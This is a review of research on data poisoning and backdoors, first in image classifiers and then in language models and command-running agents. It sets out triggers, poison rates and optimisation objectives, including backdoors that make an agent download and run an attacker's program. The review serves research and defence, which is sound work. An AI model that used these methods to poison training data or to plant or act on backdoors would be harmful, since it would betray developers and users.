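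They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. In the test with 7s and 1s, the poisoned image began as a 7 labelled as a 1, and the attack gradually straightened its lower stroke. Flipping the label and then adjusting the pixels did more damage than flipping the label alone.

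The attacker in this experiment knew the learning algorithm and every training image, an assumption Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. An attacker without the training images could use similar data instead. The small training set is a more serious limitation, since one example in about 100 has far more influence than one in 60,000. The classifier also had no filter for strange examples. In Steinhardt and colleagues' later tests on digits, such a filter kept the damage small as long as it used the true centre of each class.

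### Backdoors in road signs and faces

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network and then checks only its accuracy on ordinary images. The attacker is the trainer and controls all of the training, but Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors mainly by poisoning the training set. They began with handwritten digits, adding a trigger (a bright pixel or a small pattern) to the corner of some images and changing those images' labels. The network then gave the attacker's chosen answer for more than 99 per cent of digits with the trigger, and was about as accurate as before on digits without it. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10 per cent of the training set.

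Gu and colleagues then attacked a system that finds road signs in photographs and classifies them as stop, speed limit or warning signs. Its dataset contained 8,612 images. They added a trigger to pictures of stop signs and relabelled them as speed limit signs, but do not report how many they poisoned. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. Depending on the trigger, the poisoned networks classified 90 to 94 per cent of altered stop signs as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87 to 90 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a network trained on unpoisoned data.

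The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office. The network classified a photograph of the stop sign as a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This shows that a physical object can work as a trigger, but a single photograph is weak evidence about what a moving car's cameras would pick up.

Another test imitated a customer who downloads the poisoned US network and retrains its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived, as the retrained network was 75 per cent accurate on clean Swedish signs but 62 per cent on those with the trigger. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 25 percentage points, came only after the attacker also found the neurons that respond to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20. Someone who can only contribute data could not edit the weights directly.

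Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor its training data and can only add a few labelled images, as a dishonest member of a data collection team might. They targeted a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

In the version that needs the fewest poisoned images, the attacker takes one photograph of a face, makes five copies with slight random noise, and labels them as someone else. In all ten of Chen and colleagues' trials, the trained system identified the photograph, and all 20 new noisy copies of it, as the other person. A backdoor that works for anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses requires more poisoned images. Digitally adding purple sunglasses to 57 pictures of various people gave an attack success rate of about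 90 per cent and hardly changed the system's accuracy on ordinary faces.

Results depended heavily on the trigger. In one test, the researchers made the glasses faint in the training images, so that a human checker would probably miss them. With large black-framed glasses, 57 such images gave a success rate of only 7 per cent, but 577 gave more than 90 per cent with every pattern they tried. They also photographed five friends wearing real glasses. With 40 poisoned images, two of the five fooled the system every time they wore the sunglasses, but the other three still failed sometimes with 200.

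The 57 poisoned images were less than 0.01 per cent of the dataset, but all of them were labelled with the same person's name. Each person had fewer than 500 images on average, so the poisoned images were roughly a tenth of those the system used to learn that person's face. The same number of images might have less effect on a class with many thousands of examples.

### Clean-label poisoning

The poisoned stop signs and faces had false labels, which a careful checker could notice. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack that uses images whose labels look correct. Most of a network's layers turn an image's pixels into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer draws a boundary between classes based on those features. The attack works because two images can look quite different to a person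 and still have nearly the same features.

Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker takes the photograph of the fish, called the target t, and an ordinary picture of a dog, called the base b.
2. The attacker searches for an image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖², where f(x) stands for the features of x. The first term draws the image's features towards those of the fish, while the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. The number β sets the balance between them.
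3. The attacker leaves the result where the developer will collect it, for example on a web page. A human checker sees a dog and labels it as a dog.
4. The developer trains the last layer. The poisoned image has the features of a fish and the label of a dog, so training turns the boundary until that point is on the dog side.
5. The target fish has almost the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too. The attacker never has to alter the target or control its label.

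Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network's weights but not the training data. This is plausible when developers build on a public network and retrain only its last layer. The researchers retrained the last layer of such a network on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus a single poisoned image. They repeated the experiment with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and the attack succeeded every time. The poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, yet overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5 per cent. The attack always succeeded partly because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801) and could therefore fit every example, including the poisoned one.

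The attack is harder if the developer retrains all the layers, because training can then change the features as well as the boundary. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the network learned to represent a single poisoned frog as a frog again, while the target aeroplane stayed among the aeroplanes. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisoned images made from different base pictures, and blended a faint copy of the target into each. Training could not easily produce features that separated all of them from the target, so the target's features moved towards the wrong class while the boundary barely moved.

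With about 50 poisoned images, or 0.1 per cent of the training set, the network classified a bird as a dog in about 60 per cent of trials. Attacks meant to make it classify aeroplanes as frogs succeeded for 53 per cent of randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70 per cent of those it had classified with the least confidence before poisoning. The network was scaled down and had already been trained on clean data, and its accuracy before the attack was only 74.5 per cent.

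Researchers soon tried to make the attack work with less knowledge of the network. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, surrounded the target's features with those of several poisoned images. If a straight boundary puts all of those images on one side, the target must be on that side too, so their features no longer have to match the target's exactly. *MetaPoison* (2020) demonstrated the first successful clean-label attack on neural networks trained from scratch.

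### Testing the attacks under common conditions

By 2020 many clean-label attacks had high reported success rates, but each team had tested its own under different conditions. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, recreated four of them: the methods of Shafahi and Zhu, and two clean-label backdoors. One backdoor distorts images slightly before adding a patch as the trigger. The other gives ordinary-looking images the features of patched ones, so the patch never appears in the training data. The researchers first reproduced the original set-ups, then changed one condition at a time and ran 100 trials of each.

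The attacks were sensitive to routine choices. Developers often flip and crop their training images at random to help a model generalise. With this practice and a standard training algorithm, the success rate of Shafahi and colleagues' attack fell from 92 to 51 per cent, and that of Zhu's attack from 88 to 19 per cent. Both attacks, and the backdoor with the hidden patch, succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time against a type of network that the attacker had not used to craft the poison. Using a mirror image of the target reduced the success rate of Shafahi and colleagues' attack to 7 per cent. Some supposedly clean images were visibly distorted, including a poisoned image of a cat that was unrecognisable.

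Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that tested all the attacks under the same rules. Each attack poisoned one per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images and could change no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They added two newer methods. Bullseye Polytope refines Zhu's approach, and Witches' Brew alters images so that training on them changes the weights in much the same way as training on the target with the wrong label. The table gives success rates in per cent.

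| Attack | Original set-up | Last layer retrained, known network | Last layer retrained, unseen networks | Whole network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Zhu's method | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Not re-run | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | Not re-run | Not tested | Not tested | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor with patch | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
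| Backdoor with hidden patch | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

A classifier that gets a tenth of its images wrong will put about 1 per cent of all images in any given wrong class by chance. Most of the results in the last column are therefore hardly better than no attack. But Witches' Brew succeeded about a quarter of the time, and on TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44 per cent of the time when the network was trained from scratch and 100 per cent when the attacker knew the network.

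The limit on pixel changes also favours the defender. It is meant to keep the changes too small for a person checking the images to notice, so an attacker can ignore it if nobody checks. The benchmark also did not test attacks with false labels, so it does not undermine the results of Gu or Chen.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poison rate at 1 per cent. Success rates changed, but with no consistent pattern across attacks. Experiments with the same poison rate may therefore not be comparable if their datasets differ in size.

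### Recent replications and the limits of small datasets

Backdoors with false labels have proved easier to reproduce. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) put a white square in the corner of training images and relabelled them, as in *BadNets*, but used three simpler kinds of classifier instead of neural networks. These were trained on 8,000 images of either digits or clothing. With poison rates from 5 to 20 per cent, the backdoor worked in at least 96.7 per cent of cases, and accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points. Randomly mislabelling 20 per cent of the images lowered accuracy by at most about 7 points. The test is easy for the attacker, because the square always appears in the same place and even the lowest poison rate means 400 altered images.

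In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a clean-label attack varied widely with the image and the target class. They used the Witches' Brew method to try to have 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials per combination of image and class and a poison rate of 1 per cent. The average success rate was 79 per cent, but the attack worked every time for 59 per cent of the combinations and in fewer than 40 per cent of trials for 17 per cent of them.

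That average is three times the 26 per cent in the earlier benchmark. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the type of network, whereas the benchmark averaged over known and unseen types. They also trained for 40 passes through the data instead of 200.

Xu and colleagues could partly predict which images were vulnerable without carrying out an attack. They trained clean models from many random starting points and recorded how often the models classified each image correctly during training. Attacks on images that the models often misclassified succeeded 94 per cent of the time on average. For images that the models reliably classified correctly, the success rate fell as low as 47 per cent for some of the intended wrong classes. This fits Shafahi and colleagues' finding about aeroplane images classified with low confidence. An average success rate therefore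 understates the danger from an attacker who can pick any target, and may overstate the danger from one who needs a particular target.

Much of this research still uses the same few datasets. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), for instance, tests attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and lets backdoor attacks change each pixel by up to 16, twice the limit in the 2020 benchmark. A small, fixed dataset lets researchers train the same model with and without poison, so they can be fairly sure that the poison caused any difference. Training on it also takes little enough compute that they can run the hundreds of repetitions needed to expose a fragile attack. But researchers insert the poison directly, so these experiments cannot show whether it would survive a real developer's data collection and filtering. They also cannot show how many poisoned examples an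 attacker would need in a dataset thousands of times larger.

The techniques have carried over to larger systems. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on models that process both images and text. In one, the attacker poisons the part of the model that processes images, so that any picture with the trigger gets the same features as a chosen target picture. The model then describes the target picture instead of the one it was given.

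## Experiments on poisoned pretraining text

Pretraining a language model takes far more computing than training a small image classifier. Even a language model with 600 million weights can occupy eight specialised chips for two days. Most early experiments therefore poisoned the fine-tuning stage, which needs less computing. But an attacker who can only publish web pages usually has no access to fine-tuning data, which developers choose and check more carefully. Such an attacker needs the poison's effect to last through the clean training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

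### Four attacks followed through later training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison in pretraining text survives fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent, or 100 million, were poison. They then fine-tuned every model on clean data, first by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, and then by direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. They assumed an attacker who knows neither the model's design nor how its developer will fine-tune it. The poison consisted of invented chats in several formats, none of which the finished chatbots used.

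One attack used a trigger that made the model answer with gibberish. A website owner might plant such a trigger to stop chatbots from using their pages. After both stages of fine-tuning, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100 per cent of prompts that contained the trigger. On prompts without it, they produced gibberish no more often than clean models, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

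Another trigger made the model repeat its whole prompt, which may include confidential instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. Attackers can try to extract these without a backdoor by using a cleverly worded request. In all but the smallest model, the backdoor extracted more of the prompt than such requests did from a clean model.

A third attack needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about the poisoned topic. Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 comparisons between rival products and 50 factual ones, and the poison always favoured one side of each. In the factual comparisons it favoured a false claim, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. When the researchers asked about the same comparisons in wordings not used in the poison, the poisoned models gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative more often than clean models did.

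The failed attack was a jailbreak, in which the trigger was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones, but the trigger often made them write incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently, so a more capable model might behave differently.

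The researchers counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after fine-tuning. The gibberish attack easily met this lenient standard, so they repeated it with less poison. Poisoning 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1 per cent. The attack still clearly worked at 0.001 per cent, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001 per cent.

The models were trained on only about 5 per cent of the text that developers normally use for this design. The largest answered 51 per cent of questions correctly on a set of standard tests, compared with 63 per cent for the fully trained version. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a model trains on much more clean text.

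### How many documents a backdoor needs

Developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. If an attacker must supply 0.1 per cent of the data whatever the model's size, larger models are harder to poison. For the training set of 11 trillion tokens mentioned in the first section, the attacker would have to write 11 billion tokens and get them all into the dataset.

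Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and ran each setup three times, producing 72 models.

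The backdoor was again a trigger that made the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish has a high perplexity because it is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly broken down by that point.

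The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in every model, after each had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

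Souly and colleagues then varied other conditions in experiments that needed less computation. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Its developers have published copies saved at many points during pretraining, so the researchers could resume training partway through and add poison. The new trigger made the model switch from English to German, a more controlled change than a collapse into nonsense.

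Souly and colleagues first resumed training from the halfway point and varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on how much clean text lay between them. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many fell in the same batch. A model updates its weights once per batch, so 500 poisoned examples influence one update if they share a batch and 50 updates if they are spread over 50 batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive updates, but they did not test this directly. An attacker whose pages are scattered across the web would rarely have many in one batch.

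The stage of pretraining made little difference either. The researchers poisoned copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches, using the same learning rate for each. About four batches made up entirely of poison were enough for a high success rate in each copy. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250, perhaps partly because the poison was so concentrated. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies only to one backdoor under particular conditions.

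Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In one test, each tenfold increase in the number of clean training steps lowered its success rate by about the same amount. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they tried too few mixtures to find a pattern. At first, the backdoor sometimes responded to phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected these false activations but left much of the backdoor in place, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

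Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. They meant this to imitate safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that safety training overwrote the jailbreak. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't specifically train a model not to produce gibberish, which may be why that backdoor survived.

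Souly and colleagues did not realistically fine-tune the models from their main experiment. They showed that 250 documents can plant a backdoor during pretraining, but not that the backdoor would still be there when a company released the chatbot.

### Backdoors in agents that run commands

An agent with a backdoor can do more harm than a model that produces gibberish, because it can damage the computer it runs on. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack from pretraining to the finished agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run. This training had the same two fine-tuning stages that Zhang and colleagues used,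 followed by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when its commands did what the task required.

The backdoor made the agent write a command that downloads a program from the attacker's website and runs it. The attacker could replace the program at any time, so one fixed command would allow many different attacks.

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular AI company. Such a path might already exist on the company's own machines, so the attacker might not have to plant anything after training.

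They also compared two kinds of poison. One contained sample conversations in which the trigger led to the command, similar to the invented chats in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The other contained varied, ordinary-looking documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact.

The table gives the results for factual documents after all the fine-tuning, averaged over three training runs. The agent tried each test prompt 32 times, and the columns headed "in 32 tries" show the percentage of prompts for which it wrote the harmful command at least once.

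| Weights | Ordinary-text trigger, in 32 tries | Ordinary-text trigger, per try | Rare trigger, in 32 tries | Rare trigger, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers allowed 32 tries because an attacker may need only one success among many users. The figures per try better indicate how often one user would be at risk. The rare trigger worked mainly on certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8 per cent chance per try, about 44 per cent of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5 per cent did.

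Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor work more often. Immediately after pretraining, the largest model wrote the command for an average of 30 per cent of prompts with the ordinary-text trigger, and the three runs ranged from 1 to 85 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 92 per cent, and the later stages barely changed it. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, and that it can use what it learned from the poison once fine-tuning has taught it this format.

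Sample conversations worked much less well than factual documents. With the conversations, the largest model wrote the command for only 3.2 per cent of prompts with the ordinary-text trigger and for almost none with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but do not correct a false belief. They did not test this explanation separately.

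Several checks indicate that the poison caused the behaviour. Clean models never wrote the command, even when a prompt contained a trigger, and poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06 per cent of tries on tasks without a trigger. The ordinary-text trigger worked just as well with file paths that were not in the poison, so the models had learned the general pattern. Poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on tests of general ability, so those tests would not reveal the poisoning.

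The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret, because Hu and colleagues tested them on different tasks. They put the ordinary-text trigger in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a natural step. For the rare trigger, they used unrelated tasks and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the difference may therefore come from the tasks. Their checks without a trigger did not include set-up requests with other file paths, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7 per cent depends on the company's name.

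They also reduced the amount of poison for the largest model with the rare trigger, using one training run at each rate. They tested 1,000 prompts and counted a success if the model wrote the command at least once in 32 tries. The success rate fell from 20 per cent at a poison rate of 0.1 per cent to 0.8 per cent at a rate of 0.01 per cent. At 0.0005 per cent, which was 2,500 documents or about 500,000 tokens, it was 1.4 per cent. The researchers attribute the apparent rise, from 8 prompts to 14, to chance. The model never wrote the command for the same tasks without the trigger, so the trigger probably caused the few successes. But at the lowest poison rate the attack failed on almost 99 per cent of prompts, even with 32 tries at each, which is a much weaker result than the headline figure.

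### Planted preferences and false medical claims

Unlike a backdoor, a planted opinion concerns subjects that the clean data also discuss. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested how long such an opinion lasts. They trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on about 40 tokens per weight. The poison was short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The passages imitated comments under web pages, and the researchers estimate that a small share of text planted in such comments could reach real training sets.

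Graf and colleagues measured how strongly each model favoured the promoted company when answering questions that were not in the poison, on a scale where 50 per cent is neutral. Before fine-tuning, a poison rate of 0.1 per cent raised the score by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the effect to 7.4 points in the smallest model (about 40 per cent of the original effect) and 2.6 points in the largest (about 14 per cent).

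The passages in this test looked like chats between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. The researchers also tried passages without the user and assistant labels. These worked about as well before fine-tuning but had no visible effect on the largest model afterwards.

This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that planted opinions survived fine-tuning. Part of the difference is in the standard for survival, since a shift of 2.6 points might also count as a measurable effect. The two teams used different models, poison and fine-tuning data, so it is not clear what else contributed. Zhang and colleagues added a training stage after supervised fine-tuning, where Graf and colleagues stopped, but the extra stage cannot explain why more of the preference survived in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

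Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added medical misinformation to the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They generated the misinformation with another language model, at a cost of less than $100 for 50,000 articles. They trained six models with 1.3 billion weights on data in which 0.5 or 1 per cent of the tokens were poison. They also trained models with 4 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens. To measure the harm, they gave poisoned and clean models the openings of sentences about medical topics and reviewed hundreds of the completed passages by hand.

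Researchers quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* report that one million tokens of false claims about vaccines in the training data increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. These tokens, equivalent to 2,000 articles, made up 0.001 per cent of the data, and no trigger was needed. The poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, which cover so many topics that errors about a few barely affect the score.

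The 4.8 per cent increase is modest, and it was measured in models that complete text rather than in chatbots fine-tuned to answer questions. The planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment mostly faded during fine-tuning, so the medical result may overstate what patients would see. But fine-tuning on clean conversations might not correct a false claim about a drug they never mention.

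### Poison that never shows the target text

In all these experiments, the poison contained the behaviour the attacker wanted. A developer who knew the trigger could search the training data for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn a secret response to a secret prompt even when neither appears as such in its training data.

Their method resembles the Witches' Brew attack on image classifiers. Let g be the change to the weights that would make the secret response more likely, and let h be the change that results from training on a poisoned text. The attacker looks for the text that maximises

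(g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. When it equals 1, the changes point in the same direction, and training on the poisoned text has the same kind of effect as training on the secret.

An attacker can change a pixel slightly but not a word, so Bouaziz and colleagues treated each position in the text as a weighted blend of all possible tokens. They gradually adjusted the weights to increase the cosine, then drew actual tokens from the result.

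One use of poisoning is to help the owners of datasets, who could plant a secret in their data and later check whether someone had trained a model on it without permission. The check is whether each token of the secret response is among, say, the model's 20 most likely predictions. The responses are random, so for a model that has never seen the poison, the chance is 20 in 49,136 for each token. In a test on a model with 1.4 billion weights, the poison made up less than 0.005 per cent of the 10 billion training tokens, or under 500,000 tokens. The model's predictions matched four secret responses so closely that the probability of this happening by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poison did not noticeably affect the models' scores on standard tests.

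A number this small shows that the model learned something about the secrets, but does not measure how much harm an attacker could do. The responses were strings of one to ten random tokens, and the researchers did not test whether the method can teach a complicated behaviour or whether its effect survives fine-tuning. The attacker also needs to know the model's design and how it divides text into tokens, and must train a similar model to make the poison.

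The poisoned texts were jumbles of unrelated words, and a standard quality filter flagged every one. Searching for a known trigger would miss this attack, but ordinary quality filtering would stop the version that Bouaziz and colleagues built.

### Whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters

Researchers report poison in different ways, so the table gives all poison rates as counted in tokens. It includes one or two results from each study.

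| Study | Weights | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 7 billion | 100 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, after fine-tuning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 7 billion | 100 billion | 1 million | 0.001% | Gibberish backdoor still works after fine-tuning |
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish backdoor works before fine-tuning |
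| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | Harmful command for 10.5% of prompts with the rare trigger in 32 tries, after fine-tuning |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 billion | 500,000 | 0.0005% | The same for 1.4% of prompts, in a single run |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 52 million | 0.1% | Preference shifts by 19 points before fine-tuning and 2.6 after |
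| Alber and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 billion | 1 million | 0.001% | 4.8% more harmful content before fine-tuning |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 10 billion | Under 500,000 | Under 0.005% | Secret tokens among the likeliest predictions, before fine-tuning |

For the gibberish backdoor, there is strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training text. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, larger models also trained on more clean text. Larger models might learn more from each poisoned document, which could hide a diluting effect of the clean text. Extra runs with the two smaller models help to rule this out. Each model was trained on three amounts of clean text, the largest four times the smallest, and the same number of poisoned documents worked about equally well with all three.

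Zhang and colleagues' results point to a similar threshold. Their gibberish attack clearly worked with one million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with about 420,000 tokens and failed with about 170,000 (100 documents). The two teams used different documents, and only Zhang and colleagues tested the backdoor after fine-tuning, so the agreement is only approximate.

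A plausible reason clean text does not dilute such a backdoor is that the trigger never appears in it, so no clean example directly teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Training on clean text can still wear the backdoor away indirectly, as the Pythia experiments showed, but only slowly.

In Graf and colleagues' results, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift in a model's preference much better than their share of the training text does. This is a rough check on whether dilution matters more for opinions and facts, since clean text about Boeing or vaccines can contradict the poison. At a poison rate of 0.01 per cent, the model with 65 million weights saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points before fine-tuning. The model with 709 million weights saw about 280,000 at a rate of only 0.001 per cent, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. With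 ten times as much poison in each model, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. But the larger model may have learned more from each passage, which would have offset some of the dilution. Training models of a single size on different amounts of clean text would separate the effect of dilution from that of model size.

In Halder and colleagues' experiments, the general quality of a model fell as the poison rate rose. This does not contradict Souly and colleagues' backdoor results, because a backdoor can leave average performance almost unchanged. The poison rate matters to a developer who wants to limit general damage, but a low rate gives little protection against a backdoor.

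The amount of poisoned text that an attacker needs also depends on the behaviour. About 420,000 tokens were enough to produce gibberish reliably before fine-tuning, but a similar amount made Hu and colleagues' agent run a harmful command for only 1.4 per cent of prompts. With 100 million tokens, this rose to between 4 and 20 per cent in different runs. None of these studies tested whether the amount needed for such a complicated backdoor stays constant as the clean data grow, because Hu and colleagues used the same amount of training text throughout.

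It is also uncertain whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant for much larger training sets. Souly and colleagues' largest training set had 260 billion tokens, and one of 11 trillion would be about 42 times larger. Nothing in their results suggests that the number would suddenly rise with more tokens, but they have not tested it at that scale.

### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

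Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence that larger models are more vulnerable. They trained models of three sizes on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents can explain the difference. With the ordinary-text trigger, the success rate in 32 tries rose from 13.1 to 51.9 to 92.7 per cent from the smallest model to the largest. The middle figure is uncertain because its three runs ranged from 24 to 84 per cent, but even the lowest success rate among the largest model's runs was higher than any from the two smaller models.

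Zhang and colleagues also kept the amount of text constant. They found that larger models were more vulnerable to the trigger that reveals the prompt, but they found no clear relationship between model size and vulnerability to the other attacks.

The gibberish backdoor seems to depend little on model size. In one comparison, Souly and colleagues trained a model with 600 million weights on about 24 billion tokens and one with 2 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens. The attack worked about equally well on both.

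Bouaziz and colleagues found that their secrets were easier to detect in larger models. But they trained the largest model on 10 billion tokens and the smaller ones on 5 billion, so at the same poison rate the largest would have seen twice as much poison. The result is therefore hard to attribute to size alone.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite pattern after fine-tuning. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the largest model ended up with a weaker preference for the promoted company than the smallest, even though it had seen 20 times as many poisoned tokens. The decline with model size was uneven, because the model with 709 million weights kept even less of the preference than the one with 1.3 billion. At a poison rate of 0.001 per cent, the shifts after fine-tuning were only 1.8 points in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest, too small a difference to show that either was more vulnerable.

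The findings may differ partly because the attacks targeted different behaviours. Even a weak model can produce gibberish, so extra capability adds little. Copying out a long prompt or writing a working command takes more skill, and larger models may do better at these attacks simply because they are better at the task. This would not explain why a preference for a brand fades faster in a larger model. Graf and colleagues used the same fine-tuning data for every model size, and larger models may learn more from clean examples, just as they may from poison.

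The experiments also cover a narrow range of model sizes. Graf and colleagues stopped at 1.3 billion weights and Hu and colleagues at 4 billion. Souly and colleagues went up to 13 billion, but did not fine-tune those models. To learn how a larger model would respond, a developer could follow Zhang and colleagues' recommendation to plant harmless backdoors at several poison rates during pretraining and see which ones remain at the end.

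## Experiments on poisoned fine-tuning data, human feedback and model-generated data

An attacker who poisons the fine-tuning data faces less later training that could weaken the attack, but has to get in among a smaller group of suppliers. Contractors write many of the examples. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate them, but that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the open web. Users supply other examples. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that customers had typed into its website. Developers also download public collections of instructions and answers, such as Super-NaturalInstructions, to which anyone was encouraged to submit tasks. They also use distillation, in which one model (the student) is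 trained on the output of another (the teacher).

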